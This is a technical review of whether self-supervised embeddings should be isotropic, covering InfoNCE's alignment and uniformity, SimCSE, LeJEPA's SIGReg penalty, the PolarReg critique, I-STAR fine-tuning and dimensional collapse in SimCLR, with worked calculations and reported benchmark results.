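The gap between the actual loss and its limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of negatives, but it can be large at low temperatures. SimCLR compares each view with 16,382 negatives. If a matched pair has identical embeddings and $\tau=0.1$, the match adds $e^{10}/16{,}382\approx1.34$ inside the logarithm, while negatives spread evenly over the sphere add about 1.48. The match therefore roughly halves the pressure on embeddings to spread out. It would take about 1.5 million negatives to bring the match's contribution below 1% of theirs.

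Wang and Isola prove that even with a single negative, an encoder that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform minimises the loss, provided such an encoder exists.

An encoder that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform often does not exist. Perfect alignment gives all views of an image the same embedding, so a finite set of training images yields a finite set of points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly. An encoder also may not be able to fill the sphere if the data vary in fewer dimensions than the sphere has. The theorem therefore describes what the loss favors, but not how close a real network gets to it.

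To test whether both properties matter, Wang and Isola took an encoder trained on STL-10, a collection of photographs, with a poorly chosen temperature of 2.5, and continued training it on alignment, uniformity or both. Training on one property alone improved that property but lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier, while training on both raised accuracy steadily. So even people who hold this view think an even spread helps only if related inputs stay close together.

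### From the mean to the spectrum

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) applied the argument to language models, whose embeddings Ethayarajh had found to lie in a narrow cone. The method starts from a trained model such as BERT and runs each sentence through it twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal values, makes the two outputs slightly different. The loss treats them as a match and the other sentences in the batch as negatives.

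To show that this makes the embeddings more isotropic, Gao and colleagues take the second part of Wang and Isola's limit for $N$ sentences and apply Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_j e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\tau N^2}\sum_i\sum_j z_i\cdot z_j .$$

The double sum on the right is the sum of all entries of the similarity matrix $S=ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ is now the embedding matrix. Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on this sum.

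The next step uses a theorem that if all of a matrix's entries are positive, their sum is at least as large as its largest eigenvalue. Gao and colleagues report that most of their similarities are positive. The diagonal entries of $S$ are all 1, so its eigenvalues always add up to $N$. If training reduces the largest eigenvalue, the sum of the others must grow, and the spectrum becomes flatter.

This inference does not hold. The sum of all entries is $N^2\|\bar z\|^2$, the squared length of the summed embeddings, so it depends only on the mean, as average cosine does. Jensen's bound is the last column of the table above, which is zero for the full set, the partial set and two opposite points. Lowering the bound removes a shared direction but does not spread the variance around the mean.

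The theorem about eigenvalues cannot close the gap in the argument. It requires non-negative similarities, and for two opposite points the sum is 0 while the largest eigenvalue is $N$. Half of all similarities are negative on an evenly covered sphere, so the condition fails as training approaches this target. Even where the condition holds, the theorem adds nothing, because the diagonal contributes $N$ to the sum, so the sum cannot fall below $N$, and the largest eigenvalue can never exceed $N$ anyway.

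A lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is more useful. This eigenvalue is at least the sum of the entries of $S$ divided by $N$, so the uncentred spectrum can be flat only if the mean is small, though a small mean does not guarantee a flat spectrum.

*KaLM* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reuses the limit for language models trained on databases of facts and defines anisotropy as the average cosine between different embeddings. Jensen's bound is directly relevant under that older definition, but a reader who takes "anisotropy" to mean unequal variance would conclude too much from the bound.

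The conclusion about the spectrum can be rescued by keeping the term that Jensen's inequality discards. For embeddings with zero mean, expanding the logarithm to second order gives

$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\log\,\mathbb E_z\big[e^{c\cdot z/\tau}\big]\Big]\approx\frac{1}{2\tau^2\,\mathrm{PR}},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. At $\tau=0.1$ this is 0.39 for the full set and 1.56 for the partial set, close to the exact values of 0.39 and 1.50. The loss does reward a flatter spectrum, then, but how strongly depends on the temperature. The difference between the two sets is about 1.1 at $\tau=0.1$ and only 0.012 at $\tau=1$.

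### What changed in SimCSE's embeddings

Gao and colleagues tracked uniformity during training and found a large improvement over the original BERT embeddings. They also plotted the singular values of the embedding matrix, which fell off more slowly after training. They measured performance on seven sentence-similarity tasks by the rank correlation (times 100) between cosine similarities and human ratings.

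| Sentence embeddings from BERT | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | 56.70 |
| Whitened | 66.28 |
| SimCSE, no labels | 76.25 |
| SimCSE, labelled sentence pairs | 81.57 |

Whitening is a linear map that gives a reference set of embeddings an identity covariance matrix. It flattened the singular values even more than SimCSE did, but its gain in similarity was only about half as large. Gao and colleagues explain the difference by alignment, which whitening made worse. The labelled version of SimCSE improves alignment further by treating a sentence and a statement that follows from it as a match, and a contradicting statement as an extra negative. (It does not use class labels, so it is not a supervised objective like cross-entropy.)

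An experiment with dropout separates uniformity from alignment more clearly. Standard SimCSE scored 82.5 on the development set of one similarity task. The score fell to 71.1 without dropout and to 43.6 when both copies of a sentence received the same random dropout. In both variants, the two copies had identical embeddings. Uniformity improved greatly in all three cases, but alignment deteriorated sharply in the two variants. These results fit the view that an even spread helps similarity judgments, but they rule out the claim that more spread is always better.

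### Preparing for an unknown task

The InfoNCE argument explains why one loss favours an even spread, but not why a user should want that spread. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, offer a reason that applies to any training method. They argue that an isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution of embeddings when the later task is unknown. In many dimensions this is close to Wang and Isola's target, because the direction of a standard Gaussian vector is uniform and its length varies little, typically by only about 6% in 128 dimensions.

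Their linear argument compares two sets of embeddings that contain the same information and have the same total variance, one anisotropic and one isotropic. A user fits a linear model to labels by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. Along an eigenvector with variance $\lambda_k$, the penalty shrinks the estimated coefficient by the fraction

$$\frac{a}{\lambda_k+a},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the penalty divided by the number of examples. With $a=1$ and the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1, the model loses 20% of the signal along the strongest direction and 50% along each of the weakest. With four eigenvalues of 2 it loses 33% everywhere. If the labels depend on the strongest direction, the anisotropic embeddings are better. If an adversary picks the task, the isotropic ones are, because equal eigenvalues make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. They also win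 on average if tasks are equally likely to depend on each direction, by 33% to 38%.

Balestriero and LeCun's second linear result drops the penalty. The total variance of the estimated coefficients is then proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$, which is 2.75 for the anisotropic example and 2 for the isotropic one. The noisier coefficients need not make predictions worse, because without a penalty the coefficients adjust to any invertible linear map of the embeddings and the predictions stay the same. The large coefficient errors fall on directions where the embeddings hardly vary, and the two effects cancel. The case for isotropy in linear models therefore depends on the penalty, and if the embeddings vary in every direction, a user could get the same benefit by whitening them first.

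Isotropy is all that the linear results require. The Gaussian shape comes from two methods that predict a label from nearby embeddings. One averages the labels of all training embeddings within a radius $r$ of the query. If the embeddings are denser on one side of the query, more neighbours come from that side and pull the average towards their labels. Over all queries, the squared error from this effect is proportional to the Fisher information of the density $p$:

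$$J(p)=\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2\;\ge\;\sum_k\frac1{\lambda_k}.$$

Only a Gaussian reaches the lower bound. For a fixed total variance, the bound is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the isotropic Gaussian is the unique minimiser of $J$.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The embeddings have a smooth density with finite Fisher information and covariance, and later queries come from that same density.
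- The label is a smooth function of the embedding.
- A single number, such as the total variance, limits the covariance.
- For the nearest-neighbour result, the slope of the label function averages to zero over possible tasks and is equally variable in every direction, everywhere in the space.

The last assumption expresses mathematically that the task is unknown. It also means that this part of the theorem covers an average over tasks with no preferred direction, not the worst case. The other method, kernel regression, weights neighbours by distance. Its result does cover the worst case among label functions with limited slope and curvature, but it concerns minimising an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

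The nearest-neighbour formula also has a remainder of order $r^4$, the same order as the main term, so a smaller radius does not make the remainder negligible. The remainder comes from the curvature of the label function and its relation to the slope. The isotropic Gaussian is optimal only if these contributions do not depend on the embedding distribution. The proof treats this independence as a further condition on the possible tasks.

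### How SIGReg works

Balestriero and LeCun turn their target into a training method, LeJEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the embedding of one view of an input from another. A JEPA loss has no negatives, so something else must prevent complete collapse. Earlier methods use devices such as a second, slowly updated copy of the network. LeJEPA replaces these with a penalty called Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg).

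Testing directly whether a batch comes from a high-dimensional Gaussian is expensive. SIGReg relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if and only if their projections onto every line are identical. At each training step it works as follows:

1. Draw a new set of random unit vectors. Balestriero and LeCun suggest 1,024.
2. Project the $n$ embeddings in the batch onto each unit vector $a$, which gives the numbers $x_j=a\cdot z_j$.
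3. For each $a$, compute the empirical characteristic function $\hat\varphi(t)=\frac1n\sum_j e^{itx_j}$ at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5.
4. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, using the Epps–Pulley statistic $n\int|\hat\varphi(t)-e^{-t^2/2}|^2\,w(t)\,dt$, where $w$ gives less weight to large $t$.
5. Average the statistic over all the unit vectors.

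The characteristic function is the partition function from the earlier sections with an imaginary exponent, divided by the number of embeddings. Each term in the sum has absolute value 1, so no single embedding can dominate, and Balestriero and LeCun prove that the gradients stay bounded. They reject tests based on moments, such as the mean, variance and skewness, because a finite number of moments does not determine a distribution and high moments make training unstable. Tests based on sorted values are hard to split across processors. The computation SIGReg needs grows linearly with the batch size and the dimension.

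Matching the whole shape is stricter than matching the covariance. Balestriero and LeCun construct an X-shaped cloud of points in the plane. Its covariance matrix is the identity and each coordinate is standard Gaussian, but its projections onto some other lines are clearly not Gaussian, and the statistic rises sharply for those projections. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the penalty can still miss empty dimensions when it is computed on a finite batch.

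The full loss is a weighted sum of the prediction error and SIGReg, with a suggested weight of 0.05 on SIGReg. This weight is the only hyperparameter that balances the two terms.

### LeJEPA's reported results

Balestriero and LeCun trained networks on ImageNet without labels, froze them and fitted a linear classifier to each. Accuracy was 77.1% with ViT-L, a vision transformer of 304 million parameters, 78.5% with ConvNeXtV2-H, a convolutional network of 660 million, and 79% with the larger transformer ViT-H/14. They also trained about 50 smaller networks from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy. None of these runs needed a second copy of the network to avoid collapse.

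To test transfer to other tasks, they compared LeJEPA with I-JEPA, an earlier method of the same family, on eight image datasets. The table gives average accuracy. LeJEPA's network had about half as many parameters as I-JEPA's and trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 300. STOP is an improved version of I-JEPA.

| Labelled images per class | LeJEPA, ViT-L | I-JEPA, ViT-H | I-JEPA with STOP, ViT-H |
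|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.55% | 30.20% | 32.05% |
| 10 | 60.95% | 60.51% | 62.92% |
| All | 79.48% | 78.50% | 80.70% |

LeJEPA's results against I-JEPA are mixed, although Balestriero and LeCun write that it consistently outperforms I-JEPA. With all labels, LeJEPA was ahead of the original I-JEPA on five datasets and behind on three, and STOP had the best average in every row. LeJEPA still matched a larger network with a third of the training, which is a good result and shows that a method built around an isotropic target is competitive. But the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the result to isotropy itself.

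They also found that LeJEPA's training loss can be used to predict accuracy without labels. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.85 across training settings, and nearly 0.99 after adjusting for the weight on SIGReg. Because the loss includes the prediction error, the correlation is evidence for alignment and an even spread together, as in Wang and Isola's experiments.

### Predictions for contrastive and supervised training

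If the view is right about contrastive training, the vectors that enter the loss should approach zero mean and equal variance in all directions. Their participation ratio should rise towards the number of available dimensions, especially at low temperatures, where the loss penalises an uneven spectrum most. This prediction applies only to the projector's output, because the theorem does not cover the encoder's output. Jing and colleagues found near-zero singular values in SimCLR, which is a problem for the view unless limits on the data or the network explain them.

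On this view, supervised training should produce more concentrated embeddings. Cross-entropy and supervised contrastive loss both reward class collapse, so with ten classes and 128 dimensions, most of the spectrum should shrink as training continues. In a small illustration, Wang and Isola trained the same type of network to place CIFAR-10 images on a circle, once with cross-entropy and once with a contrastive loss. The contrastive embeddings were spread more evenly, but a circle has too few dimensions to show whether supervised training leaves any dimensions unused.

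On this view, concentration hurts only when the embeddings are used for tasks other than the training task. Balestriero and LeCun's argument for isotropy assumes an unknown task, so it does not apply to a network that will only sort images into its ten training classes. That network's embeddings should do worse if they are used for a task that depends on features the labels ignored. If two sets of embeddings contain the same information, the anisotropic set may do better on tasks that depend on its strongest directions, but the isotropic set should do better on average over tasks that favour no direction.

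## The view that useful representations need not be isotropic

Balestriero and LeCun's case for isotropy assumes that the later task is unknown and that every direction of the embedding space is equally likely to matter. Critics accept the mathematics but reject the second assumption, because real tasks have structure. A label such as "dog" depends on some properties of an image far more than on others, and a network can record which properties matter by giving them more variance. These critics consider a guarantee over all conceivable tasks the wrong standard, because it covers tasks that nobody will set.

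### When some directions matter more

Das and Chaudhari object that the guarantee holds only for the worst case over all tasks. It is slightly broader, since isotropic embeddings also did best on average in the ridge-regression example when each direction was equally likely to matter. Both the worst-case and average results therefore depend on treating all directions alike.

*MM-LeJEPA* (2026) extends LeJEPA to two kinds of data at once and shows that the nearest-neighbour result depends on this symmetry. If tasks link the two kinds of data, the slope of the label function varies more in some directions than in others, and the best distribution changes.

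Let $s_k$ be the mean squared slope of the labels along direction $k$. For Gaussian embeddings, the error term $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$ then becomes $\sum_k s_k/\lambda_k$. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{s_k}$. If the squared slopes are 16, 4, 1 and 1 and the total variance is 8, the best eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1. They give an error term of 8, compared with 11 when all four eigenvalues are 2.

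Jenkinson Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, proves a related result for linear tasks, which predict $w\cdot z$ from an embedding $z$. A positive-definite matrix $H$ describes the structure of the tasks. If $H$ is diagonal with entries $h_k$, a task can put a weight of at most $\sqrt{h_k}$ on direction $k$. $H$ also sets the budget, which fixes $\sum_k h_k\lambda_k$ instead of the total variance. The covariance that minimises the largest variance of any permitted task is then proportional to $H^{-1}$. Isotropic embeddings do worse by the factor

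$$\rho=\frac{d\,h_{\max}}{\sum_k h_k},$$

which Jenkinson Alvarez calls the price of isotropy. It lies between 1, when all the $h_k$ are equal, and $d$. With $h=(1/4,\,1/2,\,1,\,1)$, the best eigenvalues are again in the ratio 4, 2, 1, 1, and the price is 1.45.

However, the two results distribute variance across the embedding directions in opposite ways. The first gives the most variance to the directions on which labels depend most, while the second gives the most to those on which tasks can put the least weight. The second result minimises the variance of a task's output, but Jenkinson Alvarez notes that this variance is not a bound on prediction error. Knowing that tasks have structure is therefore not enough to determine which directions should have high variance.

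A further theorem shows that when $H$ is unknown, any fixed covariance shape can be worse than the best choice for that $H$ by a factor arbitrarily close to $d$. No fixed shape, isotropic or otherwise, has special status under this theorem. For example, a shape with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 is worse than the best choice by a factor of 2 if the tasks have no preferred direction.

Jenkinson Alvarez concludes that a training method should put its assumptions about structure into the step that predicts one view from another, and should constrain the embeddings only enough to prevent collapse. The resulting method, HamJEPA, replaces LeJEPA's SIGReg with penalties that keep the embeddings' overall scale and the spread of their spectrum above a minimum. Its predictor is modelled on the equations of motion in physics. After 45 passes through ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a linear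 classifier scored 7.52 points higher with HamJEPA than with SIGReg. On the smaller CIFAR-100, the gain remained in control runs whose predictor lacked the physics-based properties. The looser penalties may therefore explain part of the gain, but no run isolates their effect.

### I-STAR: changing isotropy during fine-tuning

In 2023, before this theory existed, Rudman and Eickhoff tested the question directly in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*. Their method, I-STAR, adds IsoScore* to the loss while a pretrained language model learns a specific task:

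$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^*).$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss of the task and $\lambda$ is a chosen weight, not an eigenvalue. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the embeddings towards isotropy and a negative one pushes them away from it. The score covers the token embeddings of all layers together, so the network can change its isotropy in whichever layers this raises the task loss least.

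Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and finding a question's answer in a passage. They tried $\lambda=\pm1,\pm3,\pm5$ and averaged results over five random seeds. The table compares the best I-STAR setting with ordinary fine-tuning, in points on each task's 100-point scale.

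| Model | Tasks improved, out of 9 | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6 | +0.50 | +1.22 | −0.16 |
| BERT | 8 | +0.31 | +0.74 | −0.08 |
| DistilBERT | 7 | +0.25 | +1.23 | −1.15 |

The best $\lambda$ was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task. Models with more isotropic representations generally performed worse, most clearly in question answering, sentence similarity and one of the inference tasks.

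The gains are weak evidence because many are smaller than the variation between seeds, and I-STAR had 24 extra combinations of settings to choose from, while ordinary fine-tuning had none. The best $\lambda$ was consistently negative, which is harder to attribute to selection. This could mean that lowering isotropy helps, but the search did not include $\lambda=0$, so a weak negative value would also win if raising isotropy did harm and lowering it did nothing. In 19 of the 27 combinations, the best value was −1, the weakest negative value available. The experiment is therefore better evidence that forcing isotropy up hurts than that forcing it down helps.

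Rudman and Eickhoff also tested a penalty on average cosine similarity, which earlier researchers had used to make embeddings "isotropic". The penalty moved the mean towards zero but left the last layers with IsoScore* values of 0.004 to 0.007 on a sentiment task. In 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a participation ratio of about 4 to 6. Performance gains from this penalty therefore aren't evidence that equal variance in all directions helps.

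*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* attributes the I-STAR results to compression. Lowering isotropy also lowered the intrinsic dimension of the sentence embeddings, and earlier studies had linked a low intrinsic dimension in late layers to good performance. But fine-tuning trains and tests a model on the same task, so the network can learn which directions matter, and the results do not contradict Balestriero and LeCun's argument about unknown tasks. The paper also warns that fine-tuning leaves a model few steps in which to rearrange its embeddings, and suggests applying the penalty throughout pretraining instead.

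### Clustering with anisotropic embeddings

Clustering has no training labels, so it is a fairer test of general-purpose embeddings. Ait-Saada and Nadif reported in 2023 that making text embeddings more isotropic does not necessarily improve clustering. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) compares this result with the gains other researchers had found in sentence similarity and document retrieval, and suggests that the best level of isotropy varies with the task.

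Isotropy can make clustering harder. The standard method, k-means, divides points into $k$ groups to remove as much variance as possible. Suppose two equally large, round groups in 128 dimensions have variance 1 in every direction and centres 6 units apart. The total variance is 10 along the line joining the centres and 1 in every other direction. Splitting the points into the true groups removes 9 units of variance, while splitting them in half along any other axis removes only 0.64.

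Whitening raises the participation ratio of this cloud from 83 to 128, its maximum. It also shrinks the gap between the groups, so the correct split now removes only 0.9 units of variance, while a wrong one still removes 0.64. In a small sample, chance unevenness in one of the other 127 directions could hide the groups.

The example works because the strongest direction is also the informative one. In Mu and Viswanath's word vectors, by contrast, the strongest directions largely encoded word frequency, and removing them improved similarity judgments. Whether anisotropy helps therefore depends on what the strong directions encode, which cannot be determined from the spectrum alone.

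### Why SIGReg accepts low-rank batches

Das and Chaudhari made the most detailed challenge to the isotropic target in November 2026. They claimed that SIGReg in LeJEPA does not enforce this target and, separately, that the target is wrong.

To test the first claim, they built batches of 256 embeddings that filled only $r$ of 64 dimensions. They placed random points in a random $r$-dimensional subspace and used gradient descent to move them within it to minimize SIGReg. They set the rejection threshold so that 95% of 1,000 batches drawn from an isotropic Gaussian would pass. All the batches of rank 48 passed, with lower SIGReg values than any of the Gaussian batches. At rank 32, with half the dimensions empty, 90% passed. In 256 dimensions, batches passed even with three quarters of the dimensions empty.

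SIGReg projects embeddings onto random directions. When a batch of 64-dimensional embeddings has rank 48, a random direction almost never lies within the 16 empty dimensions. Typically, about three quarters of its squared length lies in the filled subspace. If the batch has the same total variance as the target, each filled dimension has variance 64/48, so a typical projection has variance $64/48\times3/4=1$, which is the value SIGReg checks for.

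Some projections do have more variance and some less. Across random directions, the standard deviation of this variance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}},$$

or 0.10 for rank 48. But a genuine sample of $n$ embeddings is imperfect as well, and the variance it shows along any one direction is off by about $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.09 for 256 embeddings. The signs of collapse are therefore about as large as ordinary sampling error.

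Using more projections does not help, because neither the sampling error nor the effect of the missing dimensions depends on the number of projections. More projections measure the average discrepancy more precisely, but the averages for collapsed and genuine batches stay as close together as before. Larger batches help because they reduce the sampling error without changing the effect of the missing dimensions. With 1,024 embeddings, the sampling error falls to 0.04, and Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg did reject rank 48 at that size.

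The low-rank batches could even score better than genuine ones because gradient descent had removed the random unevenness that any real sample has. The sample-size formula for the participation ratio supports this explanation. It gives a genuine batch of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions a participation ratio of about 51, barely more than the 48 of a rank-48 batch with perfectly even variance.

These batches were constructed, so they show what SIGReg permits, but training may not produce anything like them. Das and Chaudhari therefore also tracked a network trained with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On 10,000 validation images, its 64-dimensional embeddings had a participation ratio of 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200. The same number of samples from the target distribution would have a ratio of 63.6, so the embeddings were clearly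 anisotropic and sampling error cannot explain the difference.

### Why ambiguous images get shorter vectors

The second claim concerns LeJEPA's other loss term, which pulls the views of an image towards their mean. Every embedding has a length and a direction. If all views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$, that image's contribution to the alignment term is proportional to

$$\rho_i^2D_i,$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of its views disagree. The same disagreement in direction costs more when the vectors are long, because their tips lie further apart.

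Suppose the views of one image disagree by 0.1 and those of another by 0.4, and a length penalty requires one image's vectors to have length 7 and the other's to have length 9. If the image with more disagreement gets the longer vectors, the loss is $49\times0.1+81\times0.4=37.3$. Swapping the lengths lowers it to 27.7 and leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. In general, the loss is lowest when images whose views disagree more have shorter vectors.

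An image's views disagree most when it is ambiguous, for example because the animal in it is small or partly hidden. The embeddings of such images tend to lie between classes, while those of clear images lie near the centre of their class. An embedding's length therefore depends on its direction. In an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent, so SIGReg and the alignment term conflict. Das and Chaudhari found that embeddings became shorter with distance from the class centre, as predicted, even in networks trained with SIGReg. The assumption that the embeddings of all views of an image have the same length also held well, changing the total alignment term by no more than 3% in these networks.

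The dependence of an embedding's length on its direction preserves something the network has learned. Das and Chaudhari sorted ImageNet's validation images by the length of their embeddings, using a network trained with their own method. A linear classifier was right on 76.7% of all images and on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings. Length also helped identify images unlike the training data, such as chest X-rays and retina scans, although it did not detect mild blurring. If length were independent of direction, it could not indicate which regions between classes are ambiguous.

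### PolarReg

Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with two penalties. One matches the lengths of the embeddings to those of a standard Gaussian. The other compares the cosines between embeddings of different images with the distribution expected if the embeddings' directions covered the sphere evenly.

The direction penalty detects missing dimensions that SIGReg overlooks. Evenly spread directions in 64 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/64, or 0.0156, over distinct pairs. In a batch of 256, the typical error in this average is only about 0.0001. If the batch lies in 48 dimensions, the average cannot fall below 0.0170, however the points are arranged.

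A third, optional penalty makes length and direction independent, which is the last condition for an isotropic Gaussian. Training without it tests the second claim. The table gives linear-classifier accuracy on ImageNet-100, and the first three rows are averages over three seeds. The last column shows how strongly length depended on direction, relative to random shuffles of the lengths.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Dependence |
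|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |
| PolarReg | 82.42% | not reported |

PolarReg, the final version, turns the length and direction penalties into a target position for each embedding, so that the same settings work for all datasets.

Comparing the first two rows suggests that enforcing the Gaussian target more strictly helps a little. Comparing the second and third suggests that dropping independence helps about as much again. This second comparison is the best evidence for the second claim, though an extra penalty can also slow learning by competing with the others. The results also depend on the baseline: Das and Chaudhari used the SIGReg weight suggested in the LeJEPA paper, but report that changing it can move LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by up to 7.7 points.

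On the full ImageNet, a ViT-L network trained with PolarReg for 400 passes reached 78.8% accuracy. VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA that Balestriero co-developed, reached 77.0% after the same number of passes, a figure PolarReg matched after 86. At 100 passes, PolarReg had 77.2%, against 75.6% for both VISReg and LeJEPA. Das and Chaudhari note that the margin over LeJEPA also depends on LeJEPA's settings, which can change its ImageNet accuracy by up to 3.8 points.

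Results on transfer to other datasets bear more directly on the dispute about unknown tasks, but they are less clear. After 400 passes, PolarReg beat VISReg on six of seven smaller image datasets. After 100 passes, VISReg was slightly ahead on average, at 81.4% to 81.0%.

PolarReg still pushes directions towards even coverage of the sphere, so none of this is a defence of low-rank embeddings. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions each match their targets, every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, no matter how length depends on direction. In 256 dimensions, a slightly sharper form of the bound puts the eigenvalues between 0.88 and 1.12, which implies a participation ratio of at least 252. Embeddings that met both targets would therefore be almost isotropic in the covariance sense, without being Gaussian.

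The better method was also more isotropic in practice. On Tiny-ImageNet, the version with only the length and direction penalties had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 out of 64, compared with at most 40 for SIGReg. The experiments are evidence against the Gaussian's independence of length and direction, and for spreading variance more evenly than LeJEPA does, although the paper's title says that LeJEPA's features should not be isotropic.

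*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) supports a similarly limited conclusion with small experiments on STL-10. A network that combined a contrastive loss with prediction of hidden image patches reached 51.6% accuracy without an explicit penalty against collapse and 55.0% with one. Accuracy could also be low even when the effective rank was not, so variance in many directions does not guarantee useful content.

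### The response from LeJEPA's side

Balestriero and LeCun, who proposed LeJEPA, appear not to have published a direct reply to Das and Chaudhari by early December 2026. The closest is *LocaLeJEPA*, which Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026), including Balestriero, published a month before Das and Chaudhari's paper. They restate the worst-case guarantee and answer earlier critics, who had proposed other targets, such as a uniform distribution on the sphere. They argue that those alternatives apply to spaces outside the Euclidean geometry that LeJEPA assumes, so the guarantee never covered them. That answer does not work against Das and Chaudhari, whose embeddings lie in Euclidean space.

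Tandon and colleagues also move away from a single Gaussian. They reason that if the data lie on a bounded, unbroken surface, a continuous encoder can only produce a bounded set of embeddings, whereas a Gaussian is unbounded. Their method uses k-means to divide each batch into neighbourhoods, subtracts each neighbourhood's mean, and pushes the centred embeddings towards a uniform distribution inside a ball. Variance should then be equal in all directions within a neighbourhood, but the neighbourhoods can sit anywhere, so the embeddings as a whole can be anisotropic. The method beat LeJEPA on every dataset they tested. On three of the networks, a version that treated the whole batch as one neighbourhood also beat LeJEPA, so part of the gain cannot come from letting the neighbourhoods sit anywhere.

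## Do contrastive objectives spread embeddings across all directions?

The contrastive loss InfoNCE is lowest when embeddings cover the whole sphere evenly, but trained networks do not reach that optimum. In SimCLR, some directions end up with almost no variance, even though the loss pushes unrelated images apart. Researchers have traced this collapse to strong augmentation, interactions between layers during training, and large learning rates. It occurs mostly in the layer that feeds the loss, which is usually part of the projector that users discard after training.

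### Empty directions in SimCLR's output

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with a two-layer projector and batches of 4,096 images. They computed the covariance matrix of the projector's 128-dimensional outputs on the validation images and plotted its singular values, which are the variances along the principal directions. Some of these values had dropped to zero, which shows that dimensional collapse had occurred even though the negatives had prevented complete collapse.

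A small sample cannot explain this. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, or about 390 per dimension, and by the Marchenko–Pastur law the sample eigenvalues of an isotropic cloud would be within about 10% of their true values. But the plot has a logarithmic axis, which makes weak directions stand out, and a few empty directions do not mean that the embeddings are highly concentrated. If 28 of the 128 directions were empty and the other 100 had equal variance, the participation ratio would still be 100.

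Ochieng (2025), in *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning*, reports a result that seems to point the other way. Ochieng trained SimCLR on ImageNet with 256-dimensional outputs. After each of the first 500 steps, Ochieng computed the matrix $M=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ for the $n=1{,}024$ unit-length embeddings in the batch, and measured its relative distance from the isotropic matrix $I/d$:

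$$\delta=\frac{\|M-I/d\|_F}{\|I/d\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Averaged over ten runs, $\delta$ started just below 8% and settled at about 3.7%. Ochieng concluded that batches quickly become almost isotropic, with a deviation of 3–4% remaining.

Sampling noise alone should produce a much larger deviation. The trace of $M$ is 1, so $\delta^2=d\,\mathrm{tr}(M^2)-1$. For independent unit vectors spread evenly over the sphere, the sample-size formula for the participation ratio then gives

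$$\mathbb E[\delta^2]=\frac{d-1}{n}=\frac{255}{1024},$$

so $\delta$ is about 50%. Any other distribution of independent unit vectors has an expected $\delta^2$ at least as large. A perfectly isotropic network would give batches with a participation ratio of about 205, whereas a deviation of 3.7% implies 255.6 out of 256. Randomly chosen images would not produce such a regular arrangement, however well the network had learned.

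The program may have left out the division by $\|I/d\|_F$, which is 1/16 here. This is only a guess, but it could explain the 3–4% figure. An isotropic sample would then give 3.1%, and the reported 3.7% would correspond to a true deviation of 59%. Another result in the paper also fits poorly with near-isotropy. The eigenvalues of $M$ sum to 1, and in SimCLR runs on ImageNet-100 the largest peaked at 0.92 on average. Since Ochieng did not subtract the mean, that direction may be a shared offset, but such batches were still far from isotropic by the paper's own measure. The 3–4% figure is therefore not evidence against the collapse that Jing and colleagues found.

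### When views vary more than images

Jing and colleagues explained the empty directions with two simplified models. The first is a network with a single linear layer, $z=Wx$, in which augmentation adds noise to the input. The loss is InfoNCE, with squared distances in place of cosines and no scaling to unit length. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=W(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1),$$

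$$\Sigma_0=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_1=\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^\top .$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are two views of the same input. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is input $j$'s share of the denominator in the loss for $x_i$, so it is largest for inputs whose embeddings are close to that of $x_i$. The weight $\alpha_{ii}$ is the share from the matching view $x_i'$.

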